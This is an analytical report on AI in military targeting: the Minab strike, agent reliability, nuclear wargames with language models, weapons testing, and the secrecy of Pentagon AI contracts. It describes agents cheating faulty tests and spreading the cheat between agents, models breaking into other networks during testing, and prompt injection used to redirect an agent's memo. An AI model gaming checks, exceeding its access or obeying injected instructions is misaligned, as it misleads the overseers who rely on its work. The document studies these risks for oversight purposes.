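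Anyone who looked at recent images could have found reasons for doubt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying Washington Post reporting, said an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that human reviewers would normally have checked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have requested a computer-vision comparison of satellite images over time. But without older and newer images side by side, they had little reason to suspect anything. Military experts did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison.

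The role of AI is less certain. Semafor's sources blamed people. The officials Bloomberg later cited listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, the wrong classification and compressed timelines. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That headline describes the retired general David Petraeus's belief about who decided, not evidence from the inquiry.

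These accounts can all be true. People failed to correct a record, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and a person then seems to have approved that recommendation. There is no public evidence that a vision model misclassified the school as a barracks, or that Claude had anything to do with choosing the target. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the reporting it summarises, which names overreliance on AI as only one contributing cause.

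Whether a human made the first error matters less when judging the value of approval. If the officials' account is right, the reviewers were in the situation described in the last row of the table. They could have studied the record for longer and still found the label "military". The process lacked independent information, and the compressed timelines made it less likely that anyone would look for some. No public information indicates whether a reviewer had doubts or felt unable to raise them.

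### The people whose job was to look for civilians

The Pentagon used to have more staff for this kind of checking. In 2022 it began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks to them in depth before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war. Michigan Public describes a reduction rather than an end, reporting that Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" a civilian-protection office that Congress had created at the Pentagon.

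Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Officials who valued the programme may overrate what it could have done, but their claim is plausible for Minab. A reviewer asked to confirm a military target had reason to look for signs of the military, whereas mapping the civilians around a Revolutionary Guard base would have given a specialist a reason to look for schools.

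More staff might not have been enough. Some analysts had already seen that the site had changed, but this information did not reach the people planning the strike. Civilian-protection staff would also have needed the authority to correct the database or put the target on hold.

### Would people do better alone?

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. In 2021 they misidentified their target and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An out-of-date map can mislead a human planner just as easily as an algorithm.

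That reply answers the claim that Minab proves AI caused the deaths, but it defends the process less well. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. A wrong record does limited damage when a team takes days to work through a short list, but when software can turn thousands of records into recommendations within hours, many more wrong records may become targets before anyone reads them closely.

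AI could also help reviewers check more. In the procedure Semafor described, a computer compared satellite images only after a person had noticed something odd. A military could instead have software first check every target against recent images and public maps, then send any discrepancies to a person. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such cross-checks, for instance against Google Maps. US Central Command seems to agree, as it tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

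In the launcher example, one agent might nominate the shed where the vehicle is parked overnight, and a second might search for reasons to cancel the strike, such as a school timetable posted online for the building next door. The officer would then weigh the arguments for and against the strike. The second agent would supply the independent information that was missing in Minab, provided that it used different data from the first. It would also create a new risk, because reviewers who got used to its warnings might stop looking for problems when it raised none. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error.

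Existing accuracy figures don't show whether analysts and software together identify objects better than either does alone. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures measure software and people separately, but armed forces use them together. A weak detector could still be useful if it prompts a careful analyst to look again.

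A fair test would give teams of officers the same past cases, with equal staff and hours, using cases where investigators have since established what was really at each site. Some teams would work without AI, some would approve or reject an agent's recommendations, and the rest would choose targets themselves and then have an agent look for mistakes. The cases would need to include stale records like the one for Minab. The organisers would count the wrong targets each team approved and the lawful ones it missed, then repeat the test at several speeds to find the speed at which the reviews stopped working.

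The test should report the number of mistakes as well as the error rate, because the government could fairly say that its targeting had become more accurate even if it bombed more of the wrong places. If people working alone hit 100 targets and got 10 percent wrong, they would make 10 mistakes. If AI halved their error rate but they hit ten times as many targets, the increase reported for Maven in Iran, they would make 50.

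The Pentagon could use its own logs to count how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected in Iran and how long they spent reviewing the ones they approved. Very few rejections could mean that the software was nearly always right or that the officers checked very little. To find out which, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the approved targets, using sources that the first reviewers did not have.

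## Are AI agents reliable enough for military decisions?

Officers will miss some of an agent's mistakes, so it matters a lot how many it makes. Better models could remove Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, but not the moral objection of many campaigners. Other opponents of further delegation doubt that any test could prove an agent safe for war, because battlefields vary too much and the enemy will look for whatever the testers missed. Evidence on reliability can still show whether delegation is unsafe today and whether that is likely to change.

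### Why agents differ from older weapon software

The Harpy drone's software has one main task, so engineers can list the radar signals it should attack, play them to the sensor and record what happens. An AI agent might instead receive an order such as "find any launchers that could threaten the port this week". The agent has to decide what counts as a threat, which databases to search and when to stop looking, and each choice affects the next.

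Instructions in ordinary language can also vary in ways that a technical specification would rule out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks, reworded without changing their meaning. Most models coped well when a tool failed or returned data in an unfamiliar format, but many did worse after a simple rephrasing. Two officers could therefore get different target lists by wording the same request differently.

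An agent's behaviour can change suddenly, as it did in 2025 when xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler after the company updated its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cites the incident in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* as evidence that suppliers and even adversaries can nudge a model towards a particular view. Engineers can usually work out which functions an update to missile software will affect, but a new version of a language model may behave differently on tasks that nobody meant to alter.

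An enemy can also attack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an intercepted message, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. An injected instruction could make the agent ignore a data source or leave a warning out of its memo, and the officer reading the memo might not notice. An Anthropic official, citing public rankings, told DefenseScoop that Claude models were the most resistant to this kind of attack. But a ranking only compares models with one another, and the best model might still fail too often for use in war.

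### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent, and if any single error spoils the result, then its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 20-step task correctly about 82 percent of the time.

| Steps | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
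|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The hunt for the missile launcher could easily take 20 steps, from the first search of the imagery to the final memo. To get all 20 right 99 percent of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.95 percent of the time. The formula underestimates reliability when the agent notices a mistake and redoes the step, or when the mistake is harmless, such as a misspelt place name.

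Errors are often not independent, which can help or hurt. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's cases rest on a false database record, every step using that record goes wrong, and the agent makes no other mistakes. It fails in 1 percent of cases instead of the 18 percent expected if errors were independent, because all the errors occur in the same few cases.

The same clustering weakens a common remedy, having several systems check one another. Three independent agents that each make an error in 1 percent of cases would all be wrong in one case in a million. If all three read the same false record, or run on models with the same blind spot, they could all be wrong in one case in a hundred. A flaw in a widely used model could also appear across a whole force at once, whereas one captain's bad habit mostly affects one headquarters.

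Errors in one task can also affect others. Khlaaf warns that AI tools for routine office work may introduce small mistakes that accumulate and reach intelligence assessments or decisions. For example, a wrong fuel figure in a logistics report could lead a planning agent to rule out the safest aircraft for a strike.

An average error rate also does not show how serious the errors are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, and testers should measure everything an agent does during a task as well as its final result. An agent might nominate the right vehicle based on a two-year-old record that happened to still be accurate. A test that scored only the nomination would count this as a success, even though the same method could nominate a school the next time.

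### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks, which required web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated customer-service cases, running each task five times. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 1. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task scores about 0.64, although both agents succeed 90 percent of the time. The consistent agent is safer to use because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

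Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Consistency stayed low even in the newest models. Other areas improved more clearly. Recent models broke fewer of the rules for their tasks, and most of the remaining violations were mild or moderate. Their stated confidence also matched their success rate more closely.

A closer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy helps an officer choose which answers to check only if the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help with that choice. On the research tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. None of the tasks was military, and an agent built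 for a single targeting job might do better or worse.

The evidence for delegation is strongest on speed and narrow skills. In the US Army's exercises with Maven, a small team did the work of a far larger one, although that comparison includes no error rate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) lists racing real drones among several tasks that AI has performed at or above human level. Racing resembles the last seconds of a drone attack, when software may react faster than a pilot watching a delayed video. But a race has a clear measure of success, and it doesn't test whether the software can recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

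There is much less public evidence that AI makes targeting more accurate. According to the Pentagon's 2024 figures, Maven was much worse than human analysts at identifying objects. The system has changed since then, but the Pentagon has published no comparable results for its newer agents.

### Wargames with language models

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they would start or widen a war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight agents led countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ran ten simulations of each in three starting situations, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

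All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. In the "neutral" scenario, which had no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 chose nuclear weapons in 0.2 percent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them in about 7 percent of its actions. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and the nations had conflicting goals from the start, so they had reasons to fight even in the neutral scenario.

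Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with human experts in a wargame. The 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, during which a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

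In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The models were poor substitutes for a group of advisers. The simulated players maintained a "farcical harmony" in their discussions, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

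Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then simultaneously chose actions that didn't have to match their announcements.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, featured in 95 percent of the games. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender and never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have considered it cautious.

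Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen to issue a final nuclear warning in one of these games and to expand a nuclear campaign in the other. Both choices stopped short of total war but left very little margin for an accident.

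The largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The project, by CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, making up 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

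Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. Much of the rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that could keep escalating, while those in the CSIS study gave a single recommendation.

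The models' advice often changed when a question was repeated, which is more worrying for military users. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of crisis prompts. For 24 percent, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

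The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 percent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

The language a prompt is written in can change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a board game in which a nuclear strike always won and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The prompt stressed winning and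 never mentioned civilians, so a high launch rate may partly reflect good play.

None of these experiments can predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Nothing was at stake, and the models may have recognised the scenarios as games. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The multiple-choice format in the CSIS study left out ordinary responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19 percent of crisis answers. Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with people. Suppliers have since released newer models than any of those tested.

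The games are better evidence of how easily a model's advice changes. If a deadline, a rephrasing or a second run can reverse its advice on nuclear weapons, similar changes might alter its advice on a conventional strike. An officer who asked the model only once could not tell whether its advice would have been different under such changes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Armed forces plan to use many agents together, and a group can behave differently from its members. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

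In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Once a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

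Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about targeting. But a targeting network could have the same weakness. For example, the software might accept a target nomination only if it cites two sources, and one agent might get an old report through by citing it twice under different names. Other agents that read the accepted nominations could copy the trick, which tests of each agent alone would miss. The officer would then see a long list of targets that appear well documented.

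Agents also sometimes act outside the limits of a test. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing.

### How testers examine a weapon

Testing a conventional weapon starts with written requirements. A buyer might specify that a missile's seeker must distinguish a launcher from similar lorries at five kilometres in light rain. During verification, testers use simulations, laboratories and firing ranges to check whether the weapon meets each requirement. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions close to combat, with other people playing the enemy. When engineers change the software, testers repeat the trials that the change might affect. Directive 3000.09 requires all of these steps for autonomous weapons.

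The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the buyer can accept. If a weapon fails with probability *f* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *f* is below 1 percent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. If they allow one failure, they need 473 trials. To be equally confident that *f* is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

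Testing against a list of requirements is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can write a complete list for "help the commander". Testers can define one job, such as finding launchers in satellite images, but staff may soon use the same model to draft orders or rank targets. Passing tests on the first job is little evidence of how well the model will do the others.

The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Testers can vary the weather, range and decoys when they test a seeker. But an agent's behaviour may depend on every document it reads and how the officer words the request, and an enemy can invent new ways to mislead it after the trials.

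Very rare disasters are even harder to rule out. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't fly test aircraft for a billion hours to show this, so engineers also analyse how each component might fail and what would happen next. They can't do the same for a language model, since nobody can fully trace how it reaches its answers.

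Test results for one model version may also not hold for the next. Agents are easier to retest than missiles, because testers can rerun a thousand saved cases cheaply, whereas every test shot uses up a missile. Most of the cost comes from establishing the right answer to each case and keeping the cases secret so that suppliers can't train their models on them.

Limited access to the models is another obstacle. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the government could do much more if suppliers shared their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anthropic said it does not share them. When the reporter asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before signing contracts, an official cited "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. The contracts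 were for prototypes, so fuller tests may have come later. Khlaaf thought that, on the public evidence, the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems.

### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work before they reach the troops. Independence matters because a programme's managers usually want their weapon to pass. Hegseth cut the office heavily in 2025, by roughly half according to Khlaaf. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a huge missile-defence project, partly prompted the cuts.

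The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today, while the Senate's defence bill would give it more work.

DOT&E was already short of capacity. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. By February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes. The auditors linked staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in their effectiveness and ability to survive in combat.

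The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. It could also concentrate a smaller staff on the riskiest programmes, and the armed services run their own tests. But the office has also become less open. In August, two members of Congress demanded an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

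These figures make it harder to believe that the Pentagon could thoroughly retest agents whenever a supplier changed a model, though they are not specific to AI weapons and don't show that any particular agent is unsafe.

### What test result would justify more delegation?

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum standards before deploying an agent and make them stricter as it gains autonomy. They think an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because good average performance could hide a rare disaster.

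A modest next step in the launcher hunt would be to let an agent nominate vehicles without an analyst confirming each one, while an officer still approved every strike. Testers could compare the agent with the existing teams on past cases with known answers, as in a fair test of human review, and set the pass mark before anyone saw the results. If the existing teams wrongly nominated 1 percent of vehicles, 299 varied cases without a wrong nomination would be good evidence that the agent was no worse. The agent would also have to find about as many real launchers as the teams did, because an agent could avoid wrong nominations by nominating nothing.

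The cases should include stale records, decoys, civilian lorries and documents with planted instructions. Testers would run each case several times in different wordings, and count it as a failure if any run produced a wrong nomination. They would test the agents together, with the shared records they would use in the field, since Vaid's results suggest that separate tests are not enough. Any error that could have killed many civilians would block approval, however well the agents did on average. People independent of both the supplier and the command that wants the agent would choose the cases.

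A pass would justify only that one step, for that version of the model and in similar conditions. If the supplier changed the model, the agent would lose its approval until it passed again. A pass would not justify removing the officer as well, because without the officer's check a force might reasonably demand fewer than one wrong target in 10,000. Showing that the agent met that standard would take about 30,000 cases with no wrong target.

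No exercise reproduces an enemy who is really trying to win. Armies already accept this limitation when they use exercises to judge officers and ordinary weapons, so it is a reason to extend delegation slowly rather than refuse it forever. A force could begin in areas with few civilians, have people reinvestigate a random sample of the agent's nominations, and return the task to analysts if the agent's error rate was higher in the field than in the test.

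## Checking secret contracts and deployments

A test result applies to one version of a model, so it is of little use unless someone can confirm that the armed forces are running that version. Someone must also be able to find out when other limits on delegation are broken, such as the government's promise to obey the law or a supplier's contractual ban on a use. On classified networks, few people outside the chain of command can find this out.

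### Who can see what

Four kinds of information may be secret. The contract's terms set out what the Pentagon may do with a model and what the supplier may block. Amendments can add tasks or networks after the public has read about the original deal. The model version matters because the military's model may behave differently from the one the public knows. The fourth kind is operational use, which covers what people asked the model and what they did with its answers.

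Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. In the launcher hunt, someone could read the whole contract without learning which model drew up the target list, or read a full log of the hunt without learning whether the contract allowed it.

| | Terms | Amendments | Model version | Operational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | excerpts and redacted files | some dates and headings | little beyond company announcements | press reports and published inquiries |
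| Congress | a committee can demand them | a committee can demand them | a committee can demand it | classified briefings, or a committee inquiry |
| Inspectors general | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless the defense secretary blocks an inquiry |
| Courts | if a lawsuit raises them | if a lawsuit raises them | if a lawsuit raises it | rarely |
| Cleared company staff | if their job requires it | if their job requires it | usually | depends on the supplier, and may be nothing |

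Members of the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if an agency refuses, but agencies may black out classified information and trade secrets. It can also be easy to miss that a contract exists. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command that only logged-in users can find in the federal procurement database. The contract was already active when OpenAI announced its surveillance terms on 2 March. A promise in OpenAI's main agreement with the Pentagon doesn't necessarily cover a separate contract like this one.

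The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the department's records, formally has the widest access. The office can examine how a command chooses its targets. Its *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* announced a review of whether forces in Latin America and the Caribbean had followed the military's six-phase targeting process. In a similar review of the Iran war, the office could check how long officers spent on each of Maven's recommendations. But the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, and must then give Congress the reasons.

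Courts review only the material brought before them in a case. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed much of what the public knows about its contract, including the wording of its old restrictions and officials' emails. Companies that stay on good terms with the Pentagon don't create similar public court records.

### What the released contracts show

The fullest public set of contract documents also came from a lawsuit. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that it had obtained more than 400 pages under FOIA with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept links to the group as a host of the files. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

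The readable parts describe a much closer relationship than a software sale. Under an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements, the companies may receive test datasets for military tasks and briefings on "operational missions and threats". In return, they comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and what may come next. Google also agreed to give briefings, some of them classified, on how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation.

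These exchanges could make the models safer for military work, because engineers who know nothing about targeting are unlikely to look for the mistakes that matter most. They could also make the tests less reliable, because a high score would mean little if a supplier had trained its model on the datasets later used to test it. The Pentagon would need a second set of test cases that no supplier had seen.

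The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that such forecasts tend to focus on speculative dangers that suit the companies. The Pentagon has good reason to ask for the forecasts, since the companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but it can't use them as a substitute for an independent assessment.

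Later versions of the contracts list more things the supplier must provide, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can tell that the work expanded, but not whether a company agreed to build a travel assistant or a tool for ranking targets.

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 is the only one in the set that covers classified networks. Its clause on posting engineers to combatant commands also covers "service components, and theatre components", but the clause is not evidence that any engineers have been posted.

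The same agreement has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might cover what OpenAI can monitor and whether the company can block a request, the two main uncertainties about its safety stack. Or it might cover how the Pentagon supervises its own users. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received. That is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

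Outsiders also can't use the February agreement to confirm the stricter surveillance terms that OpenAI announced on 2 March. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on that language but had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement reflects its red lines, but outsiders can't compare the signed text with the announcement.

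### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003 lists what OpenAI had to deliver, including the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon left the passage about these models unredacted and later denied that it was part of the contract.

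The definition gives no number and doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce. It could cover a model that stopped refusing to summarise reports about bombings, which would be more useful and hardly more dangerous, or one that helped with anything a cleared user asked, which would have almost no safeguards of its own. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a model for targeting would have to refuse less.

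The Intercept had several reasons to think the document was final. Its request covered only signed contracts, and none of the released files was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit also confirmed to The Intercept that the signed contract included the clause.

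Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then said in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon came to release it, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

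OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force, but OpenAI's denial is broader. Its spokesperson said that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language, and that the Pentagon proposed it and then removed it at OpenAI's request. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier version had included it.

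OpenAI's account is plausible. Government offices do sometimes release the wrong file, and the signature of 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not which one. However, the only evidence for the account is the word of the two parties, and neither has produced the signed text. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. OpenAI could be right about the phrase, and the contract could still contain a similar requirement in other words.

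Two short passages, the definition in the signed P00003 and whatever replaced it on 27 February, would settle most of this. By early December there was no public sign that the government had released either. If the denials are right, the Pentagon's own lawyer at first misidentified the signed version of the contract. Anyone checking these deals would therefore need to confirm which text is in force before judging whether the Pentagon has followed it.

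### What suppliers know about use

The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had been part of the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court record, which shows that the company could see little of how the military used its models. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models against Iran, including for "target identification". But a company can't enforce a rule about strikes without knowing which ones involved its model.

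OpenAI should be able to see more because it runs the model itself. But a security clearance doesn't give staff access to everything, because secret work is often divided into compartments and staff see only those their job requires. In a letter of 23 March to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Warren (2026) asked which queries, data and outputs its cleared staff could see under such rules. She also asked how OpenAI would know that someone had crossed a red line, and whether its researchers would hear of a use beforehand or only afterwards. The answers would show how much of the safety stack works in practice.

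Even an engineer who saw misuse might not be able to tell anyone at the company who had the power to act. Two days later, six senators asked six companies whether cleared engineers had a way to alert leaders who lack a clearance, and whether any contract restricted the company from telling Congress about unlawful use (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026).

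Suppliers that want to keep their contracts may also avoid asking questions, because the appeals court counted the argument over an Anthropic executive's query among the grounds for treating Claude as a risk.

If suppliers could see everything, their staff would learn whom the United States was hunting, and a spy among them could pass that information on. The staff would also see queries without knowing the orders or intelligence behind them, so they might mistake a lawful operation for misuse. It would make more sense for the supplier to help keep reliable records and for an official inspector to read them.

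### Requests from Congress

Senators have asked for most of the missing information. In March, Warren asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for the full terms offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, how those terms differed, and how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information. Senator Warner's group asked the companies which models they had supplied and for which classified environments. The senators offered to receive that answer by classified courier, so secrecy alone was not a reason to withhold it.

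On 6 July, after the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven suppliers. She requested each company's signed contract with every modification, and asked what its cleared staff could see and whether it could stop a particular use that crossed a red line. Her office also urged the companies to publish the contracts in full.

Warren's letter to Hegseth the same day included questions that could be answered in a sentence or two, such as whether all eight contracts had the same terms and whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were those it had agreed to by 28 February. She wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had said only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

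No substantive answer to these letters appears to be public, though the Pentagon or the companies may have replied privately or in classified form. An individual senator can request a contract but can't compel anyone to produce it. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually controls that decision, and Warren and Warner were in the minority in 2026. The campaign group Common Cause (2026) had addressed its own letter about oversight of the Pentagon's AI to the leaders of the armed services and intelligence committees, who have more power to get answers.

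IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September Warner and two other senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give the inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures. One was the Minab strike. In the other, US forces reportedly called off an operation after a special operations command distributed intelligence that AI may have invented. The senators also asked whether there had been any undisclosed serious failures.

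All three hold leading posts on committees that oversee the military or its budget, yet in their letter they relied on press reports for both incidents. They may have known more from classified briefings and been unable to say so. IANS notes that the material they released did not independently establish that either failure occurred.

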